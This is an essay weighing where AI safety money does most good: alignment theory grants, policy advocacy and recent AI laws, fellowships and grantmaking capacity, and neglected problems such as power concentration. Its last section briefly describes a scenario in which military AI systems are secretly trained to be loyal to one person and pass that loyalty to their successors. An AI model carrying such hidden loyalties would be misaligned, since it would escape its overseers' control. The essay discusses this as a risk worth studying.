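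The proofs will rest on assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy, so Resolution also plans to test its theories by experiment. It is trying several approaches because it knows of none that is highly likely to succeed alone. If six independent approaches each have a 10% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one works is 47%. But Resolution's approaches aren't fully independent, because they all depend on making progress quickly enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance that research automation arrives too late and every approach fails, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance of success. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 37%.

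The grant goes against the survey's ranking, in which debate came 32nd and theories of deep learning 68th. Resolution argues that theory has become more tractable since then because AI can now do serious mathematics, such as disproving Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Proofs also let researchers reject bad ideas without relying on experiments. This is a good reason to discount the survey's low ratings for theory, but it is still hard to judge which theorems matter. Irving co-wrote that argument with Bowkis, and Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

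Resolution's size also has drawbacks. It will compete with smaller groups for experienced researchers, who are already scarce, and doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. It has a small budget for grants to other groups, which may make up for some of this.

The grant also makes this kind of research less neglected for the next donor. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment theory received $20 million a year and Resolution adds $50 million. If returns are logarithmic, another dollar then does two sevenths as much good as before. Other newcomers are entering the area too, including RESI, a non-profit founded partly by cryptographers. It wants to design AI with safety properties that researchers can analyse in advance, because testing can find failures but can't show that none remain.

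A small donor who likes theory could therefore look for researchers whom Resolution won't hire, especially younger ones with their own ideas. If Resolution can show that AI can explore many research questions in parallel, it hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million. Before contributing to that larger sum, large donors should ask independent experts to check a sample of the results, including some that Resolution's reviewers have already approved.

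## How much can policy work and political advocacy achieve?

Research on AI safety reduces risk only if developers act on it. Customers don't always reward them for doing so, but a law can require it. From January 2027, for example, developers of the most advanced models will have to report critical safety incidents to New York State within 72 hours.

### From an idea to a law

Several kinds of work go into a rule like this. Policy researchers work out which incidents a government needs to hear about and how quickly. Someone then has to turn their advice into legal text, where small choices matter. For example, a duty to report when a company reasonably believes something has gone wrong covers more cases than a duty to report confirmed incidents. Lobbyists ask particular legislators to sponsor the text and defend it in negotiations. Public campaigners try to make voters care, so that legislators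 gain by supporting the rule. Electoral spending influences who gets elected and shows other legislators that they could lose votes over their positions. If the rule passes, officials still have to enforce it for it to have any effect.

Campaigners can also pressure companies directly, as animal advocates did over cage-free eggs. But cage-free eggs cost a food company little, whereas safety standards strong enough to prevent a catastrophe might threaten an AI company's whole business. A law also binds every company in a market, including those that don't care about their reputation.

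### The case for more advocates

If one of these steps is slowing the others, extra money does the most good there. Michael Dickens thinks that persuasion and drafting are slowing the rest. His 2025 review of the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, covers 34 areas and 77 organisations, but concentrates on advocacy about existential risk and on how AI will affect animals. Two of its four top recommendations are to talk to policymakers about existential risk and to write bills for them to sponsor.

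Rethink Priorities' summary of the review estimates that work on putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much money as technical and policy research combined. Dickens also cites a count based on LinkedIn profiles, which found three governance researchers for every governance advocate. If returns are logarithmic and doubling either kind of work would do equal good, the funding estimate implies that the next dollar is at least ten times as valuable in implementation as in research. Under the same assumptions, the LinkedIn count implies that the next worker is three times as valuable in advocacy as in governance research.

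Both figures are uncertain. Dickens writes that he didn't seriously try to measure how much work goes into each activity, and job titles don't show how much time researchers spend briefing officials.

Dickens's other arguments don't depend on the exact ratio. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25% to 75%, so a field that spends 10 or 20 years reaching a consensus before it lobbies will probably finish too late. Legislators who would support a bill often won't write one themselves, and a specialist law firm can do most of the drafting without knowing much about AI. He also considers good regulation more achievable than solving alignment. Researchers can say with some confidence that they are nowhere near a solution, but it's less clear how hard it would be to pass good laws that the public already wants.

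Dickens acknowledges that he has no background in policy, spent three months on the whole review, and gave an hour to some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis. He also assumes that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book on American lobbying that he cites, found that most factors didn't predict which side would win. One of the best predictors was how many former policymakers a side employed, so a new advocacy group may achieve little until it can hire such people.

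The bigger gap is that Dickens spent little time working out which policies to advocate. He thinks that many would help and that legislators can improve a weak law later. But even if lobbyists are scarce, it isn't worth hiring another to promote a harmful bill.

### Money that is free to lobby

American tax law helps explain why research gets more money. Most AI safety organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the charity may not support or oppose candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Under the formula that many charities choose, the limit rises with the budget but never exceeds $1 million a year. Donors can't deduct gifts to a group under section 501(c)(4), but the group can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as its primary purpose is social welfare.

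Private foundations face extra paperwork if they fund 501(c)(4) groups, and most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes don't support them at all. Advocates argue that this makes money for these groups scarcer. In 2025 the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government, while the largest 501(c)(4) group in AI safety spent $310,000. Another $1 million would have more than quadrupled that group's lobbying spending. The comparison exaggerates the opposition to safety rules, though, because companies also lobby about chips, copyright and government contracts.

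A donor can calculate how much more good a dollar must do at an advocacy group to make up for the lost tax deduction. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. Since 2026, the first 0.5% of income given away, here $25,000, earns no federal deduction. The other $975,000 saves tax at 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could instead give that $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) group, without a deduction. This does more good if each dollar achieves more than about 1.5 times as much there as at the charity. If advocacy is anywhere near as neglected as Dickens thinks, and as tractable as research, it easily exceeds that threshold.

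But an organisation's legal form is only a rough guide to what it does. Palisade Research and PauseAI US are charities that do advocacy, and they are short of money too. Some political groups are now well funded. Public First, the network of campaign groups that favours stronger AI safeguards, spent about $15 million on a single primary election in 2026.

### Five attempts at rules

Five recent proposals give some idea of how tractable policy is.

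| Proposal | Strongest demand | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | No release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans and reports of critical incidents | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | No release of unsafe models | Law, without this demand |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Government access to models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary in name, but officials have since restricted two companies' releases |
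| Britain's Manchester Compact (November 2026) | International agreement that humans stay in control of AI | Proposal for 2027 |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. Dickens treats the bill's failure as a near miss. He was partly right, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, but SB 53 relies on disclosure and doesn't forbid companies from releasing dangerous models.

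New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with a nearly word-for-word copy of the California law. The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, negotiated some of the differences back in. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Their safety plans must describe their precautions in detail, and a new state office will oversee them.

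The sponsors of New York's AI safety bill lost its ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have covered companies based on their computing spending. The final law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which leaves out start-ups that have raised billions from investors but have little revenue, as well as many Chinese developers. According to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, these changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

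Dickens thinks weak laws lead to strong ones more often than not, based on a brief look at historical examples. In New York, California's SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a milder text to fall back on, but it also gave the sponsors of the state's own AI bill a minimum to improve on.

State laws may also not last. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

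Six months later, Trump's own administration went further than either state. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

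Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to launch it broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no company will now treat the scheme as voluntary. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

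This episode shows that the case for policy research is stronger than Dickens suggests, at least for work that officials could use at short notice. Dickens also claims that governments lack the will to regulate AI much more than they lack expertise. In June 2026 the American government suddenly had the will, but it didn't have public criteria or a procedure that companies could predict, and drafting those takes expertise.

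The British proposal is the most recent and the least certain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents this as the core principle of a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks. None of the leading AI companies has its headquarters in Britain, but they want to do business there, and other countries could copy its rules. Every government can endorse human control in principle, so the compact's value will depend on whether the final text requires anyone to do something they wouldn't have done anyway.

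### Voters and campaign money

Regulating AI is popular. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. For years, though, few people felt strongly about it, and legislators can safely ignore a view that doesn't decide votes. Dickens cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which people worried that AI could end humanity but ranked it only sixth among such threats.

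By November 2026, the issue of AI was deciding some votes. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Americans rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These results don't necessarily show support for rules on superintelligence, because a person who votes against a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills or noise. The company can also build the data centre in another county.

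The industry's political spending has achieved less than its opponents feared. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Like cryptocurrency companies in 2024, it built up a huge fund to reward friendly candidates from both parties and punish unfriendly ones. Its main target was Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, in his run for Congress in New York. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he lost the primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him.

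Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Lasher votes much as Bores would have, the more than $23 million the two sides spent changed very little in Congress. The money may have mattered more as a signal to other politicians. A legislator thinking about sponsoring an AI bill now knows that doing so could provoke an expensive campaign against them, and that the other side may pay for their defence.

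After that race the networks became more cautious. A week before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. One exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, but so did most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races, so a national swing probably explains much of the result. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Dickens had predicted in 2025 that the next Congress might well be friendlier to regulation. The new Congress still can't override a Trump veto without many Republican votes.

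### How much credit can advocates claim?

Advocates and their opponents both have reasons to exaggerate what advocacy achieves. Advocates need donors, and opponents like to portray a law as the work of a well-funded lobby.

Hochul's opening offer on the RAISE Act shows roughly what the law would have been without further bargaining, so we can estimate unusually well what that bargaining achieved. It added the shorter deadline, the wider duty to report, the more detailed plans and the new office, which are useful but modest gains. The two sponsors and the legislature's leaders won them, so advocacy groups can claim only part of the credit, for whatever they did to help the sponsors hold out.

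It's harder to credit advocates with the June 2026 order. The Center for American Progress traces it to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. No campaign brought about that announcement, but policy researchers may have influenced the order's content more than its timing, since they had been recommending tests before release for at least three years.

Burnham's proposal also has several possible causes. ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns on extinction risk, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. But Burnham also had evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had also warned that nobody can reliably show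 that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. Britain set up that institute in 2023, when worries about catastrophic risk had reached the prime minister's office, so people who raised those worries years earlier may deserve some of the credit for the proposal.

These corrections can greatly reduce an estimate. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 60%, and negotiations leave the final law with a quarter of the original bill's benefit. The campaign's expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, of the original bill's. If a similar law would have passed two years later anyway, the campaign should be credited with only two years of that benefit. Still, a small share of a national law's benefit may be worth far more than the few million dollars a campaign costs.

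### Halt, deterrence, rules or resilience

Donors who fund advocacy also have to choose what to advocate, and specialists agree most about precautions inside AI companies. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. On average, 98% agreed that the leading companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any, so advocates could still work to make outside audits mandatory.

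In a broader survey by Rethink Priorities, 107 people who knew the field said how they would feel about funders supporting each of 53 intermediate goals in AI governance. Rethink Priorities published the results in 2023, but the respondents answered in October and November 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a political issue. Their views on what governments would accept are now badly out of date.

There is much less agreement about the final aim. MIRI and others want governments to halt progress towards superhuman AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains how this might work. Governments would cap the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and could build the limits into specialised AI chips. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, but could avoid this liability by building more limited tools.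 Aguirre expects such tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.

A halt could work even if nobody solves alignment, and it would address concentration of power as well as takeover. But people would die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Dickens considers this loss tiny next to extinction, provided that future generations count. The argument can hold even if we count only people alive today. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths. A one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. By this measure, someone who thinks the whole risk is smaller than that should oppose the delay.

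The harder problem is getting rival countries to agree. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, proposed relying on deterrence instead. They expect that if a state sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI, it will sabotage the project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. Deterrence doesn't require trust, but states must see what their rivals are doing and recognise when a project has gone too far. That threshold is less clear than in nuclear deterrence, because AI progress is gradual and a missile launch is a distinct event. Dickens thinks mutual sabotage between the United States and China would probably reduce existential risk, but prefers cooperation because sabotage would also do damage.

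Supporters of incremental rules want to start with what legislatures will pass. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. Start-ups could then experiment freely, and legislators would not have to rewrite the law for every new kind of model. Such rules can give officials information and experience before they need stronger powers. But the rules may be far too weak if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and the gap in New York's law shows that their effect depends heavily on which companies count as large.

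Unlike the other aims, the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to drastic restrictions has almost no opponents. Much of the June 2026 order is resilience work. Under it, agencies are to find and fix software flaws and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These measures limit the damage from AI-assisted attacks, whether by a person or a rogue system. They would help much less against AI that can outthink defenders everywhere at once.

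These aims overlap. A halt, a deterrence policy and a licensing law would all need a way to find out who is training which AI systems, so work on monitoring computing power is useful to people who disagree about the rest. The aims conflict when political support is limited. Advocates of a halt may worry that a mild law will satisfy the public, while advocates of mild laws may worry that talk of a halt will frighten away moderate legislators.

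### Can advocacy backfire?

Some people in the field believe that advocacy does harm by default. Dickens takes this seriously because he respects some of them, though he doesn't understand their reasons. His best evidence is about protests, which are more controversial than most lobbying.

Protests happen where people already care about an issue, so comparing towns with and without protests doesn't show what the protests changed. Some researchers get around this by using rain, which keeps people at home but has nothing to do with their politics. In 2013, Madestam and colleagues studied rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on one day in April 2009. Where it didn't rain, more people came, and Republicans won more votes in the following year's elections. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the civil rights movement found that nonviolent protests in the 1960s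 moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. In laboratory experiments where people read about a real or invented protest, peaceful protests also gain more support. The evidence on disruptive tactics such as blockades is mixed.

A peaceful march about AI is unlikely to turn the public against regulation. Dickens infers that milder kinds of advocacy are even less likely to backfire, but says he has no direct evidence for this. His rough calculation still ranks talking to policymakers above organising protests.

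The Tea Party study is also only partly reassuring, because those rallies succeeded by helping one party beat the other. AI safety currently has supporters in both parties. A campaign that won over Democrats by antagonising Republicans could count as a success in a similar study but make a lasting law less likely. Public First and Leading the Future each run a separate arm for each party, partly to avoid this. But because Anthropic is one of Public First's main backers, voters and politicians may come to see safety rules as Anthropic's cause, which would let rivals dismiss the rules as an attempt to hold back competitors.

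Advocacy can also backfire, as when earlier warnings that AI would be immensely powerful encouraged some listeners to try to build it first. Dickens therefore wants advocates to stress that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it. This seems sensible, though officials who hear about AI's hacking abilities may still conclude that their own country needs them.

Successful advocacy can also give governments powers that they misuse. For years, people had asked for the American government to be able to stop the release of dangerous models. In June 2026 it used that power against Anthropic, a company it was already fighting in court, without a specific law or published criteria. Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of AI regulation, said that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight.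 That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with libertarians about regulation, also warns that a president could use such a system to favour allies and punish enemies. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Advocates who ask for the power to stop dangerous models should ask for those limits in the same bill.

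## How much does it help to train people and start organisations?

Someone who is good at safety research or policy work can spend the next year doing it or bringing in others. Recruiting may achieve far more if it brings in several capable people who each stay for years. This is the multiplier argument for field-building.

### The multiplier as a formula

A course or fellowship adds roughly

worker-years added = N × (1 − a) × q × (T − d).

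N is the number of participants who go on to work on AI risk, and a is the chance that each would have done so anyway. Their quality, q, is how much they achieve compared with a typical worker in the field. T is the number of years in which the work can still make a difference, and d is the delay before they start contributing.

Suppose two people spend a year running a fellowship, and 20 participants then join the field. Each had a 70% chance of joining anyway, needs a year to get started, and then does 80% as much as a typical worker. If five years remain, the fellowship adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 4 = 19.2 worker-years.

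The organisers gave up two worker-years. If each fellow also takes a tenth of a year from a senior researcher who achieves twice as much as a typical worker, mentoring will use the equivalent of another four worker-years. The fellowship would then have to add more than six worker-years to be worthwhile.

| Case | Chance of joining anyway | Quality | Years left | Worker-years added | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
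| Original example | 70% | 0.8 | 5 | 19.2 | 6 |
| Most would have joined anyway | 90% | 0.8 | 5 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Less time left | 70% | 0.8 | 2 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Most would have joined anyway, and recruits are weaker | 90% | 0.5 | 5 | 4.0 | 6 |

The formula leaves out the cost of the recruits' salaries and the benefit of helping people who would have joined anyway to join sooner. In the original example there are 14 such people, and bringing each of them in six months earlier would add another 5.6 worker-years. For a very selective programme, earlier entry may be most of the benefit, because its participants are the people most likely to have joined without it.

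### Early attempts to measure it

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published models of this kind for several field-building programmes. The models' unit was a year of work by an average machine learning scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as defending models against deliberate attacks. The Center counted a professor as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. It discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, so one year of research now was worth about six years of research done eight years later.

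In the models, each million dollars produced 19 research years when spent on a summer course for undergraduates, 140 on a student group at a top university, 170 on paying an unusually talented scientist directly and 340 on small undergraduate research stipends. Delay greatly reduced the estimated benefit for the youngest participants. A $9 million programme for high-school students appeared to add 3,100 research years, but the estimate fell to 43 after adjusting for delay, lower productivity early in a career and people leaving the field.

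Most of the models' inputs were quick guesses by staff and other practitioners. One social event at a conference cost $5,200 and was estimated to be worth 150 research years, which is hard to believe. The models also assigned no value to the work of lobbyists or politicians. The estimates help show which assumptions matter, but they can't establish that any of these programmes works.

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an outside evaluation. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* followed 101 participants from three online camps. Twenty-one who had published nothing on AI before the camp published something afterwards, not counting work that came out of the camp. After excluding people with earlier research experience in the area, the evaluators judged that eight had plausibly changed career because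 of the camp.

A survey gave less certain results. Four of the 24 people who replied (17%) called the camp pivotal, but if it changed no other career among the 249 people who had attended, the share is 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5–10% and the cost at about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. By comparison, a typical grant for a year of independent study in AI safety was $53,000.

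This evaluation is more informative than the 2023 models because it followed real careers. But it had no comparison group, so some of the eight might have changed career anyway. It also couldn't measure how good their research was, and two directors of the firm that carried it out had attended the camp.

### Where fellows go

Fellowships are longer and more selective. MATS, a twelve-week programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has trained 446 people in four years. It reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded an organisation. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reviewed the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found around 80% still in the field, though it presents this figure as only a rough indication.

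These figures don't show how much difference the fellowships made. People who apply for a safety fellowship already want to work on safety, and the programme picks the most promising of them. MATS (2026) made about 120 offers for its summer cohort from some 2,200 applicants. If 70% of the best rejected applicants also end up in the field, the fellowship raises its fellows' chances from 70% to 80%. A cohort of 120 would then add 12 workers to the field, even though 96 of its alumni would have safety jobs.

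Hardly anyone has measured how much it helps to train people and start organisations. An evaluation specialist new to the field audited 17 training programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found none that had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants.

Programmes could do this without rejecting anyone at random, by comparing the careers of applicants just above and just below the cut-off. The two groups are probably much alike, because according to MATS, what it learns from applications explains at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison in biomedicine, using government records of applicants for American research fellowships, and found that the fellowships improved later research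 careers. However, this method measures the effect only on borderline applicants, and a fellowship may do most of its good through two or three exceptional people.

In 2025, MATS asked alumni of its fellowship what the programme had done for them, and 123 replied. They mentioned stronger CVs, professional connections and mentors' references a total of 75 times, and better skills 32 times. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact, since successful alumni are more likely to answer. A better CV may only help one candidate get a job that another would have done nearly as well, but it also saves time for small organisations that struggle to assess applicants.

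### Too few grantmakers and founders

Muehlhauser, whose 2012 guide put meta-work alongside strategy and direct work, now leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. In a May 2026 post for the funder, he argues that the field has too few people who can spend its money well. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, he says, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

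A hire who directs $50 million mainly gets the money spent sooner, because most of it would go out later anyway. If a dollar spent this year does 20% more good than a dollar spent next year, spending the $50 million one year earlier does about as much extra good as adding $10 million to next year's spending. That is a large contribution for one person, and good judgement about where the money goes could add more.

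The funder also says it lacks people to give the money to. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because nobody promising had applied to run one. Its examples include:

- policy work in important countries that the field has overlooked
- better specifications of how AI models should behave
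- security software that could block attempts to steal a model
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- ways for companies and countries to calm a crisis
- technology for checking that countries are keeping an AI treaty.

The May 2026 post also lists a credible scorecard of AI companies and more independent auditors as gaps. To fill such gaps, grantmakers work out what kind of organisation is missing, look for a founder and persuade them to take the money. This takes far more staff time than assessing applications, and the funder had to close one of its open calls for proposals to free up that time.

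In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and announces talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch, and from $20 million to more than $200 million to grow. They don't need a legal entity to apply for the smallest grants. Coefficient Giving recommends that they first talk to anyone already working on the problem, since a new team inside an existing organisation may be the better choice. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* cautions that a project on its list of ideas may already have people working on it. The list therefore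 shows what one funder wants more of, but it is only a rough guide to neglectedness.

All of this comes from an organisation that is recruiting. Muehlhauser's posts advertise jobs, and Tailwind needs applicants. Some evidence supports the claim, since the funder often hires fewer people than it planned and extended its May deadline because too few had applied. But these facts also reflect its high standards. One reader named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary grantmakers who direct millions after a month or two of work.

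Muehlhauser replied that some organisations with funding gaps want money from a different funder, some could use more money well but not well enough to meet his funder's bar, and others are waiting for staff to review them. He added that recent graduates can do the job well, but the funder can hire only so many before it needs more managers. Another reader noted that the graduates he gave as examples had all been to Harvard or Oxford. So this funder does have a shortage of people who meet its particular standard, but in some cases it could ease the shortage by lowering that standard.

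A funder's own list of gaps may also miss good projects. EA Funds, which launched a fund for transformative AI in 2026, accepts applications from anyone because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. It also points out that established organisations can receive large grants only because someone once made a small grant to get them started.

### Are founders worth more than researchers?

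An ordinary recruit often takes a job that someone nearly as good would have filled, but an organisation might not exist without its founder. Kidd (2025) argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who build organisations. Kidd, who helps run MATS and acknowledges the conflict of interest, reports that the number of applicants to be MATS mentors grows by 50% each year, while the number of working researchers grows by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times as large in eight years, but Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large.

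Several replies to *AI safety undervalues founders* are sceptical. A safety non-profit can carry on for as long as funders like it, even if its work is useless, whereas a company that sells something useless soon runs out of customers. The non-profit's founder also has to judge which problems matter, with no manager to ask and little feedback. One reply therefore recommends founding an organisation only after some experience in the field, or with an experienced partner. The incubator Catalyze Impact produced 11 organisations in a single round, which shows that support can help find founders, but it will take years to learn whether their work was useful.

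### Recruits who make things worse

*How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (Kidd, 2023) lists the standard worries about growing the field quickly. Newcomers may outnumber the available jobs and lower the quality of the field's thinking, and some may end up making AI more capable.

In the discussion of Kidd's essay, a person who helped with recruitment workshops for MIRI between 2018 and 2020 says the participant they most clearly influenced began with little interest in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. The recruiter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm.

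Such cases seem to be rare among fellows. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 1.4% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, though fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left safety work may have been less willing to reply. If 2% of the people a programme brings in work on capabilities, the programme still does good overall unless each of them does at least 49 times as much harm as each of the others does good. If the figure is 20%, that threshold falls to four times. An ordinary engineer seems unlikely to do 49 times as much harm, but someone who founds a leading AI company might.

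Safety work inside these companies is harder to classify. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time to work on safety. People who think Anthropic makes the world safer will count these hires as successes, but those who think its safety work mainly helps it sell more powerful models may count them as losses.

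One critic claims that half of recent MATS fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputes this and says fellows' measured ability has risen consistently. MATS's analysis supports neither view, since mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. But mentors mostly see how well fellows do research, while the critic's complaint is that fellows don't understand what the research is for.

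### When to stop recruiting

Delay is a bigger problem for field-building than for most direct work. The fellowship in the original example adds 4.8 worker-years for every year its recruits are active, so they need 1.25 years to make up for the six worker-years it uses. With a year's delay before they start, the fellowship is worthwhile only if more than 2.25 years remain. The fellowship with weaker recruits, most of whom would have joined anyway, adds one worker-year per year, so it is worthwhile only if more than seven years remain.

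Coefficient Giving instead concludes from short timelines that growth is urgent. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so it thinks money is worth more to them today than in two years, especially if a large increase in donations is coming. The two arguments can both be right, because a short deadline increases the advantage of starting a programme now rather than next year, but also makes the programme less likely to produce results in time, even if it starts now.

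If every recruit spends their time finding more recruits, nobody does any research or writes any laws. By the same arithmetic, recruiting is worthwhile only while enough time remains for the recruits to do direct work, so organisers should expect to move into direct work themselves as a deadline approaches. Nobody knows when the deadline is, which is a good reason for the field to recruit and do direct work at the same time.

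### Counting the scarce people

People usually measure neglectedness by budget, which is misleading when something other than money limits the work. Suppose funders have $200 million for new organisations, each of which costs $5 million and needs a capable founder, but only 20 such founders exist. The funders start 20 organisations and have $100 million left over. They could start another organisation if they found another founder, but not if they raised more money, so neglectedness here depends on the number of founders.

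A headcount can mislead in the same way. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. AI may widen this gap, because experienced engineers notice bad designs from AI systems that beginners often accept. Organisations also expected that they would need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If each senior researcher can supervise four juniors and every place is taken, another junior adds little, but another supervisor lets four more start.

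Shortages of money and people aren't entirely separate, since a funder can offer higher salaries or pay senior staff to mentor. Some projects have capable people ready to start and lack only money, including those that Coefficient Giving can't or won't support. Holton and Yagudin point out that an unanswered research question could be a sign of either shortage. A donor can often find out which by asking an organisation whether it has money for posts it can't fill, or has turned away good candidates because it couldn't pay them.

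## Do outcomes other than AI takeover deserve more attention?

Capable people are scarce, so it matters which AI problem they choose. Most people who worry about catastrophe work on preventing an AI takeover. Some researchers think an additional person would do more good on another problem, because far fewer people work on the others.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its list of the world's most pressing problems. It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and gave more room to speculative problems such as the treatment of digital minds and "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Because so few people work on power grabs, it thought that joining them might be even more important than working on AI takeover. It recognized that this could be wrong if the problem looked less pressing once more people had studied it, or if progress on the other problems left little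 of it to solve.

The same revision dropped "meta" problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because they are hard to rank against the problems they help solve. A later version of the 80,000 Hours list brings part of this work back. It includes extreme power concentration among the core problems, and AI-enhanced decision-making and digital minds among "emerging priorities".

### Power in too few hands

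Large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Hadshar (2025), describes what could happen if AI workers made that cooperation unnecessary. Someone could secretly train military AI systems to be loyal to them, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors. An AI company could grow so rich that the government relied on it for taxes and had less reason to look after its citizens. People who got most of their information from that company's AI might not notice this.

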